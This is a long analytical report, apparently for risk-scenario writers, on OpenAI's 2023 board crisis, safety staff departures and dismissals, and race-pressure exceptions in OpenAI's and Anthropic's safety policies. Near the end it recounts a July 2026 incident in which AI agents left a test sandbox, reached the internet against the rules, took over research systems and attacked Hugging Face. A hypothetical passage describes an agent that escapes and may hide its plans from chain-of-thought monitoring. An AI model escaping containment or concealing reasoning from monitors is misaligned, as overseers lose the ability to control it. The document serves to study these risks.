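The law firm WilmerHale conducted the investigation that Altman had agreed to, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the directors had described their reasons accurately and acted within their broad discretion. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without hearing Altman's response to their concerns. The firm attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

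The finding that the board was allowed to dismiss Altman is compatible with the finding that his conduct did not require it to. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind either finding because, according to *The New Yorker*, OpenAI never released a written report. The committee that commissioned the review consisted of directors who had joined under the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever, who had little reason to favor them, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

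### What witnesses added under oath

Much of this evidence became public through *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable mission. In May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Altman had misled the board. Musk's lawyer promised to appeal.

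Toner testified that no single act had led to the vote. Fortune (2026) reported that the directors had seen what they called a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said they had come to doubt what he told them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) recounts that she had joined a nonprofit she believed could resist investors, but its board could do its job only if the company's leaders kept it informed.

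Murati's testimony is harder to place on either side. She said Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive, yet she had wanted him to stay, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had voiced extreme concern that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it, according to the same report.

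According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same episode, which involved GPT-4 Turbo. But he conceded in his deposition that he had heard about it only from Murati, had not asked the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

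Several witnesses had interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever had founded AI companies, Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Their accounts of Altman still agree on many points, and some come from people who supported his return. But the accounts are less independent than they look, because Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from Murati.

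### Five things the board did not have

By the test of effective challenge, the independent directors had a stronger incentive to challenge the chief executive than directors on most boards, because they had no shares to protect. They were weaker on competence and influence, and the effects of these two gaps can be separated.

**Independent information.** Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever prepared for about a year. But he called the final process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. His memo named people the directors might want to question, but he did not speak to several of the people it discussed because it "didn't occur" to him, and he recalled no conversation with other directors about speaking to them. This left the board in a weak position to defend its decision when others asked for evidence.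 The memo's flaws cannot explain the employees' revolt, since hardly any employees had seen it.

Nadella said he could not get clear answers from the directors and suspected jealousy, as Courthouse News reported in *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. Murati also pressed them for a fuller justification. McCauley heard that Altman and Brockman were meanwhile calling employees to tell them about an "evil coup". A fuller public explanation might have kept Microsoft neutral and given undecided employees a reason to wait. It would not have persuaded everyone, because Murati had supplied much of the evidence and still wanted Altman to stay, fearing the company would fall apart without him.

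The board had no viable successor to Altman. Its first interim chief executive was trying to bring him back, and its second arrived when staff were already resigning. Two other candidates reportedly turned down executive jobs. For anyone who mainly wanted the company to survive, Altman was the only available leader who could plausibly keep it together. This made it harder for the directors to hold out, though even a willing successor would have needed staff to stay.

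Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal. When about 97% of them threatened to leave, the directors faced the loss of the company they were supposed to oversee. Executives told the directors that destroying OpenAI would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it could be consistent. The board could perhaps have held out if every director had believed this, but Sutskever did not. He later testified that he had supported Altman's return to save the company. Some employees may also have been motivated by money, because the removal endangered a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

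Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, could not outvote the directors, but its job offer made the employees' threat to resign much easier to carry out. They could leave with their colleagues and their chief executive for a company that had computing power and rights to OpenAI's technology. Nadella testified that he wanted to keep the group together and stop its leaders from joining rivals. He also had a business to protect, because he had made Microsoft heavily dependent on OpenAI. The offer and the employees' revolt together probably decided the outcome, since many signatories might have hesitated to resign without the offer, and Microsoft would have had fewer ways to press the board without the revolt.

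Secrecy contributed to several of these gaps. Sutskever sent his memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them. The directors could hardly sound out employees, brief Microsoft, interview witnesses or recruit a successor without Altman hearing of it. Secrecy may have been necessary to hold the vote, but it left them unprepared for the following morning. A scenario writer who treated the missing successor and the hostile investor as independent events would underestimate the chance of both occurring.

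### Was it a safety check or a mistake?

Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the dynamics of the dismissal are still contested three years later. On one reading, the dismissal was a safety check that people with money and jobs at stake overrode. The directors, who had no duty to investors, had tried to act on serious doubts about the chief executive. Toner's claims about safety processes and Murati's evidence about the review support this reading. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of those who left.

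WilmerHale's finding that product safety did not motivate the decision counts against this reading, though less than it first appears, because directors can have no complaint about any particular model and still conclude that they would not find out if one were dangerous. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert, was asked to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and misled colleagues about it. He said a board could not accept that, even if the model proved safe. The verdict did not establish the facts he was asked to assume.

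On the other reading, a poorly prepared board made a bad decision and others rightly reversed it. Sutskever's deposition is probably the best evidence for this, because he was one of the four directors who voted for the removal. The board relied on second-hand claims, gave Altman no chance to reply and, within a day or so, was discussing handing the company to a competitor. If the directors were wrong about Altman, the revolt worked as a safeguard against a reckless board.

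But the people who forced the reversal could not have known that. The letter appeared three days after the dismissal, before anyone had investigated, and most signatories knew only the board's brief public explanation and what colleagues were saying. They may have been right, but they had not examined the evidence. The later review does not prove them right, since it found the removal permissible.

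The evidence suggests that the directors had some basis for their distrust of the chief executive and that they handled his removal badly. It does not establish whether OpenAI would have become safer under someone else.

A scenario writer can leave that question open by running the same events twice, once with directors who are right and once with directors who are wrong. In both runs, the directors need reliable evidence, someone to run the company, and enough employees willing to carry out the decision, and an investor can undermine them by offering those employees jobs elsewhere. Rules that stopped staff or investors from resisting would help a board that was right but entrench one that was wrong. An independent investigator with access to witnesses and a successor who had agreed in advance to serve would be useful in both cases.

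### When the board orders a halt

Suppose a board learns on Tuesday that a model already on sale gives novices real help in making a pathogen, and orders the company to withdraw it. The chief executive disputes the test. Most of the engineers, who have seen only a one-sentence explanation, refuse to carry out the order and threaten to resign. A major investor that runs the model on its own servers offers them jobs and keeps providing the model to customers. The model remains available all week, and by Friday the directors must back down or risk losing the company.

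Delay is worse here than it was in 2023. Altman was out of his job while OpenAI's board and staff argued about him, so the board's decision was in effect until somebody reversed it, whereas a halt has no effect until somebody carries it out. But employees might accept a halt more readily than a dismissal, especially if the board could show them the test result. The November case is one event at one company, so it can suggest how a board might fail but not how likely that is.

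OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 changed several parts of this scenario. The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of it and Microsoft about 27%. According to 中财网's *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026), the Foundation also holds special shares that let it choose almost all of the company's directors, in addition to its control over safety and security. It would keep these powers, including the formal authority to order a halt, even if it sold its ordinary shares.

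The people who would give the order have less separation from the business than the independent directors had in 2023. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, reports that nine of the eleven directors on the Foundation's board also sit on the company's board. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026 to meet a condition set by California's attorney general. They bring expertise that Campbell found lacking in 2023, but they hold only two of the eleven votes. Altman has been back on the board since March 2024.

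OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors to report concerns, along with the law firm's findings. The hotline could give directors an alternative to relying on one executive's screenshots. But the new structure does nothing to make engineers carry out an order they reject.

The investors' position has changed too. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology are no longer exclusive and OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider, so a halt might have to reach several companies. The restructuring also removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, which gives it more to lose. OpenAI confidentially filed for a possible stock market listing in June 2026 but had not decided when to list, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. After a listing, a halt could cut the value of employees' shares within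 minutes.

| Item | A halt under the 2023 structure | What the restructuring changes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting condition | The board can overrule the leadership but relies on it for information | The Foundation has the final say on safety, but most of its directors also serve the company |
| Trigger | The board orders the withdrawal of a model, and staff and a major investor refuse | The Foundation gives the order, possibly while the company is selling shares to the public |
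| Safeguard lost | The board's power to stop a release, because nobody carries out its order | The same power, which may also fail earlier if directors hesitate to harm the company they serve |
| Early signs | One executive supplies most of the evidence; the directors have no successor in mind | Safety specialists are repeatedly outvoted; contracts do not require cloud providers to obey a halt |
| Question for the company | Who would switch off the model if the chief executive and most engineers refused? | Would a majority vote for a halt that cut the share price, and could every provider be made to comply? |

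The outline needs different opponents if the company has different owners. Stokel-Walker reports that when Anthropic went public in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint a majority of directors. An outside investor would have less voting power there, so the scenario's writer should have the trust's directors order a halt that the founders oppose, and consider whose instructions the engineers would follow.

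## Safety staff who left, were dismissed or were reorganised, 2024 to 2026

When nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign in November 2023, the board gave way within days. Safety staff have since left a few at a time, with far less leverage, but even one departure can disable a safeguard. A company may lose the expertise to run or interpret a test, or a person or team with the authority to delay a launch. The people who stay may become less willing to report problems, and outside evaluators may lose the employee who answered their questions. A scenario should specify which of these has happened, because the remedies differ. For example, hiring another biologist restores expertise but does not make colleagues less afraid to report problems.

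### The departures of 2024

OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than all of humanity. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team almost at once. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities for some time and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He added that his team had been "struggling for compute". An article in Lawfare concluded that OpenAI no longer seemed to take catastrophic risk seriously. Leike's complaint supports the narrower conclusion that a company can publicly promise resources to a safety team and not deliver them.

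Nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August 2024, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit that April. He told Goldman (2024), for *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 16 of roughly 30 remained. He thought people were "sort of individually giving up", although he could not speak for all of them. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems and welcomed rigorous debate about risk. Kokotajlo's count excluded people working on the safety of existing models, and some of the 16 were doing similar research in other teams. The count is therefore better evidence that OpenAI lost expertise on future systems than that it became less able to test its current models.

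Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity. The company then said it would release former employees from the promise. Such agreements make silence hard for a scenario writer to interpret, since someone who leaves without comment may have had no complaint or may have had a lot of money at stake.

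### A merger and a disputed reorganisation

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving the company. He had joined in 2021, and his work included the tests for dangerous capabilities. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain took over from Heidecke on an interim basis. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, pointed out that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in less than two years.

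News of the leadership change came out on 10 July. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, later investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and nearly all the data it analysed came from 7 to 13 July. There is no sign that either event caused the other, but the overlap shows that a risk scenario could realistically start with a change of leadership during an incident.

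In August the *Financial Times* and OpenAI disagreed about whether the Preparedness team still existed, but agreed that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI's ability to improve itself, all of whom reported to Jain. Constantin noted that nobody appeared to have lost a job, but she thought that no single team had an overall view any more.

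OpenAI's reply implies that Jain understands all the risks together. A company in this position can check this by inventing a case that no single specialist covers. Suppose a model is only moderately good at hacking and biology, but can combine the two to break into a laboratory and misuse what it finds there. The cyber lead and the biology lead would each report an acceptable score, and having them report to the same person wouldn't help if nobody examined the combination.

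### A resignation from Anthropic

Researchers have resigned with warnings from Anthropic as well as OpenAI. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* described resignations at both companies in the same week of February 2026. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted far more attention, and his posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives".

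Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic. According to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the three years of research he mentioned included his time at OpenAI. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he no longer stood to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned OpenAI equity but criticised both companies.

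He feared that people under pressure to race would eventually cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". He did not accuse Anthropic of a particular lapse, and said he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He also thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes helped people justify pressing on. Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, but it had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed where the two conflict.

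Coxon's account is therefore weak evidence for any of the four losses. After four months he can have taken little knowledge with him that only he had, and he did not describe losing an argument over a launch. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, so at least some of his colleagues felt able to speak. His account is mainly a forecast of what competition will do to oversight, which a scenario writer can use as a motive.

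### The dismissal of three researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They published their letter to the company's oversight bodies on 8 October. OpenAI replied on X the next morning that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not specify what each researcher had done.

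The three explained themselves one by one:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said the company gave his communication with METR as the reason for his dismissal. Talking to METR, he objected, was his job.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models easy to monitor. According to the letter, he consulted board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
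- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. The letter recounts that she asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, that the IT department failed to act, and that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

They also denied leaking material to *The Information*, a news site, and wrote that its article had undermined their own work.

Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that the three believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken. The letter describes their conduct and its effect on colleagues but leaves the company's motive open. Balesni was more direct on X, writing that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

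The fairness of the dismissals depends largely on how clear the rules were. OpenAI says they were clear, but Korbak and colleagues wrote that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the investigation. Both could be right if the company had a clear general rule about sensitive information but no specific rule about what an employee could tell an investigator. OpenAI had good reason to be strict, because details of a model with critical cyber capabilities could help an attacker. It may also have had legal reasons not to discuss individual employees. But without the policy or the findings, outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair.

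### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson resigned the same week and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework.

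Robinson criticised OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and repairing them. He accepted that the company "has thrived by trial and error", but argued that this approach guarantees occasional failures, which grow with the power of the systems, and that eventually one could be too large to repair. He cited a warning by Paul Christiano, the OpenAI Foundation's new director, that a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control could come very soon. He also said that after the Hugging Face incident, monitoring raised an alarm about a training run but did not stop it, and someone ended the run by hand two and a half hours later.

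Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear plants and busy airports, where layers of backup and slow planning prevent one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026), a Chinese account of his essay. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." He also called for a new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much stronger ones.

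OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These mostly technical improvements don't address Robinson's complaint that a company rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. His reactor analogy is also limited, because reactor engineers know the physics of what they operate, and the equivalent science for AI is one of the things he says is missing.

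### Which losses the evidence supports

The October dismissals are the clearest case of lost expertise. Korbak had worked on why the Astra models had become harder to monitor through their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Reviewers can read this text for signs of a harmful plan. Balesni had studied the same method, and both had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. The letter does not give the number of remaining staff who could take over their work, so the size of the loss is unknown. Robinson's remark about aircraft and reactors concerns experience that a company never had, rather than expertise it lost. In a scenario, this gap would exist from the start, without anyone having to leave.

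The evidence that safety staff lost authority is more mixed. The best example is Superalignment's trouble getting computing power, if Leike's account is right. The July 2026 merger could have had a similar effect, because safety staff now report to someone who is also responsible for research. But in late September OpenAI proposed rules under which the head of safety could veto a training run. About a week later, it shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed the company's own safety tests, so its safety staff probably still had some influence.

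Whether staff have become less willing to report problems depends on what they believe about the dismissals. Even if OpenAI dismissed all three for good reasons, an employee who knows only that Korbak lost his job after talking to METR may decide to say less. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid and were left "guessing where the line is". They have an interest in that account, and they no longer worked at OpenAI when they gave it. However, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slower development, which suggests that many were willing to disagree in public before October. An anonymous staff survey from before and after the dismissals would be much better evidence than either the account or the petition.

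California's whistleblower law would do little to protect an employee in Korbak's position, because it does not cover a routine conversation with an outside evaluator.

The evidence for lost contact with evaluators comes from the same episode, but it shows a risk more than an actual loss. METR had already published its report on the incident in late August, and OpenAI said in October that it was working more with outside testers. Korbak and colleagues feared that the company would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR or restrict evaluators' access, even though Altman had promised in September that access would be similar to an employee's. In any case, a friendly contact at a developer isn't enough to secure a full investigation. Redwood Research's agreement with OpenAI confined its investigation to the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack and excluded related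 events, such as the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

### Ordinary turnover, or something worse?

People change jobs often in a fast-growing industry, and safety researchers are in demand. Robinson wrote that three and a half years had made him one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees, so short stays there are normal. Staff who leave can also take their expertise to another developer, as John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led alignment work there, did when he went to Anthropic in 2024. Companies also fill vacancies. By 18 August, less than six weeks after Heidecke's exit became public, an OpenAI spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety" without the word "interim".

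Kokotajlo's figures are harder to explain by normal turnover. If a fifth of a company's researchers left in a normal year, a generous rate invented for illustration, about four out of 30 people would leave in eight months. Kokotajlo counted about 14. His estimate is rough, and he made it after he had left himself, but it would have to be very wrong to fit that rate. It does not show why people left. When a team loses its leaders and its project, several members may leave at once without any disagreement about safety.

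Average turnover is also the wrong measure for a safeguard that depends on a few people. If three people understand a test and each has a 20% chance of leaving within the year, the chance that all three leave independently is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now add a 5% chance that the company dismisses or reassigns the whole group together. The chance of losing all three becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.0576,

or about seven times as much. The company's turnover rate would barely change. A reorganisation or a joint dismissal is a common cause, and a manager who looks only at the yearly rate will miss it.

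There are reasonable arguments for merging safety with research. Researchers who train a model can correct a problem months before a separate team would see it, and an executive in charge of both groups can move people and computing power to a safety problem without asking a rival department. Superalignment was disbanded even though it was a separate team with its own promised budget. The drawback of a merger is that when safety conflicts with a deadline, a single leader may settle the matter alone, whereas two executives would have to argue about it and the chief executive would hear of the dispute. A developer could keep most of the benefits of a merger by letting the head of safety take disagreements straight to the board's safety committee.

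The number of people who can run and interpret each important test without help would be a better guide to whether OpenAI's safeguards have become weaker than headcount alone, because ten new testers may know less than the two they replace. It would also be useful to know how long those people have done this work and how long their posts stay empty when they leave. The company could compare these figures with the same ones for its other researchers. It could also ask a newcomer to repeat an old test from the written instructions alone. If the newcomer cannot reproduce the result, the company has lost expertise.

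### When nobody knows whom to ask

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent breaks out of a test environment. The company's best test for whether other copies are planning the same thing compares the model's written reasoning with its subsequent actions. Three people understand the test. The next day, the company dismisses two of them for sharing confidential documents, and the third resigns in protest.

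On Thursday the test suddenly stops finding anything suspicious. Either the model has become safer, or it has begun to hide its plans, or somebody has changed the format of the logs. A junior colleague suspects the logs. One of the dismissed researchers or the outside evaluator the company invited in last month could confirm this in ten minutes. She contacts neither, because nobody has told the staff what the dismissed researchers did wrong and she doesn't want to be next. Instead she asks her manager, who asks the lawyers, who promise an answer on Monday. Over the weekend the company keeps the model running for its own engineers because the latest result looks good.

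The dismissals may have been justified, but the company was wrong to carry them out during an incident without arranging a handover or telling the remaining staff whom to consult.

| Item | The experts leave during an incident |
|---|---|
| Starting condition | Three people understand an important test, and the rules for talking to outside evaluators are unwritten or disputed |
| Trigger | The company dismisses two of them during an incident, and the third resigns |
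| Safeguard lost | First the expertise to interpret the test, then the willingness to ask for help and the contact with the evaluator |
| Early signs | No deputy has ever run the test alone; staff ask the lawyers before answering routine questions from evaluators |
| Question for the company | If these three people left today, who could interpret the test tonight, and whom could that person call without asking permission? |

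An exercise can test how a developer would handle an incident after losing safety experts. The organisers start an ordinary incident drill, then announce after an hour that two named experts are unavailable and that nobody may contact them. They record how long it takes someone to interpret the result correctly, and whether anyone calls the evaluator. Afterwards they ask the participants in private whether they would have called the evaluator in a real incident.

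## Race pressure, written exceptions and the Hugging Face incident

A developer can keep all of its safety staff and still lose a safeguard if a rival's progress makes managers so unwilling to delay a release that they stop looking for reasons to. This pressure usually comes through a launch date. If the sales team has promised a model for October and a test needs three more weeks, the testers may run a shorter test instead.

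Tests can also get shorter for good reasons. OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it was releasing better models more often and needed tests suited to a "faster cadence of model deployment". Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. If the advisory group wants more evidence, slower studies follow, including work by human experts. If a model stays below the automated tests' warning levels, the group may clear it without a slower study. This saves weeks if the automated tests are reliable, but it also makes it easy for a group that is short of time to ask for less evidence.

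Thresholds leave similar room for judgment. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed one by weighing all the evidence, including doubts about the tests, and honest people can disagree about a result near the threshold. A company in a hurry can therefore keep choosing the more convenient reading without lying about a score. If that is not enough, it can change the policy. OpenAI and Anthropic have both added provisions about competitors to their published policies.

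### OpenAI's exception for a rival's release

The 2025 framework has a section on marginal risk, which is the risk that one company's model adds to what other companies' models already create. Suppose a rival releases a model that helps novices make pathogens and puts no filter on it. OpenAI reasons that such a release could make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, and that its own safeguards would then prevent less of the harm. It therefore reserves the right to lower the safeguards it requires for that type of risk, on four conditions:

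- It has rigorously confirmed that another developer has such a system without comparable safeguards.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Public acknowledgement is probably the most valuable condition, because outsiders can tell whether it has happened. The comparison with the rival offers less protection than it seems to, because a rival with no safeguards sets a very low bar. OpenAI does not define a "meaningful" increase in risk, and the people who judge it may have a stake in a launch. The clause sets no date or event for restoring the old safeguards. It also names no special decision-maker, so the leadership presumably decides after hearing the advisory group, as it does for other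 releases.

OpenAI's public summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes only a rival that "releases a high-risk system", whereas the clause in the framework also mentions a rival that develops one. OpenAI cannot test a model that a competitor has not released, so it would struggle to confirm anything about that model rigorously.

A rival's weak safeguards can also influence an ordinary approval. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. None of the four conditions applies to that judgement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so a careful reader might notice if the argument relied heavily on the risk from a competitor's models.

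Whether the exception is reasonable depends on how attackers behave. If they all look for the least protected model, a strict filter on OpenAI's model stops few of them and hinders legitimate biologists. But some attackers will use the product they already pay for, and others will choose OpenAI's model because it is better at the task. A weaker filter would help both groups. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is the right one, but judging whether it is met requires knowledge about attackers that no developer is likely to have in the week after a rival's launch.

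### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

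Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compared the old and new texts on the blog of GovAI, a research organisation. The main changes were these:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors |
| Current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | A requirement | Still a requirement, whatever competitors do |
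| Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves | A requirement for more capable future models | A recommendation to the industry |
| Models that automate AI research | Anthropic would write a case that the risks were acceptable once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | A similar case is a recommendation, for models that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
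| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, and a public roadmap of goals that do not bind the company |

Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments were always conditional and that the revision changed the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if others were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do or if it has a clear lead.

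Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards that the most capable models would need. Anthropic cited RAND's description of security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

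Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision, added a reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Writing in a personal capacity, he said he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause alone, at great cost and, he thought, with little public benefit. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. His account shows scenario writers how a strict rule can weaken the test that is supposed to trigger it, because people are more likely to want a negative result when a positive one would have severe consequences.

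Karnofsky also argued that no frontier developer would pause for long on its own, and that some companies close behind would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He preferred to admit this early because he thought a company that waited to drop its promise until it became inconvenient would send others a worse signal.

Not all critics accepted this. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer believed any developer's promises. The escape clause is only a partial answer to them, because Karnofsky himself accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

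Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny that a frank report will not. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. On balance they prefer honesty to commitments that a company won't keep, but they wanted Anthropic to bind itself in less demanding ways, for instance to a minimum number of safety staff or to board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

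Anthropic's two promises to delay don't cover a close race against one careless rival, where the pressure to hurry would be greatest. Under the first, if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. Under the second, if every competitor with a similarly capable model can make such an argument, Anthropic will match them before going on. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the fourth update since February, still lists the appendix that contains these promises.

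Anthropic added a check that OpenAI's clause lacks. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report. If a comparison with competitors plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board and Anthropic's independent trust must approve it too. If the comparison plays a smaller part, Anthropic must describe it but does not need their approval. The outcome of a scenario could therefore depend on a single meeting where the chief executive and the officer discuss whether the role was major.

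### Who could have stopped the run at OpenAI?

The best-known failure of 2026 happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. AI agents left the isolated test environment, took over parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI does not mention its written exception in explaining the incident.

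Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Booth (2026) wrote in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited but could have been much worse if the models had behaved the same way inside a hospital or a power grid.

OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to intervene. The June alert in this timeline comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarised the company's technical report, and the rest from OpenAI's own post:

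| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July response were unaware of the message board and of how much the messages mattered |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
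| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brought down an internal service | The security team opened an incident and repaired the service, and the evaluations resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it | The agents remained active in OpenAI's own network |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led to a wider investigation | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and connected them to the attack |

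On-call staff considered stopping the evaluation in June and decided against it, so the company had people in a position to act. However, it failed to bring together the information they needed. The May observation might have changed the decision in June or July, but the leaders in charge of the July response did not receive it in a form they understood.

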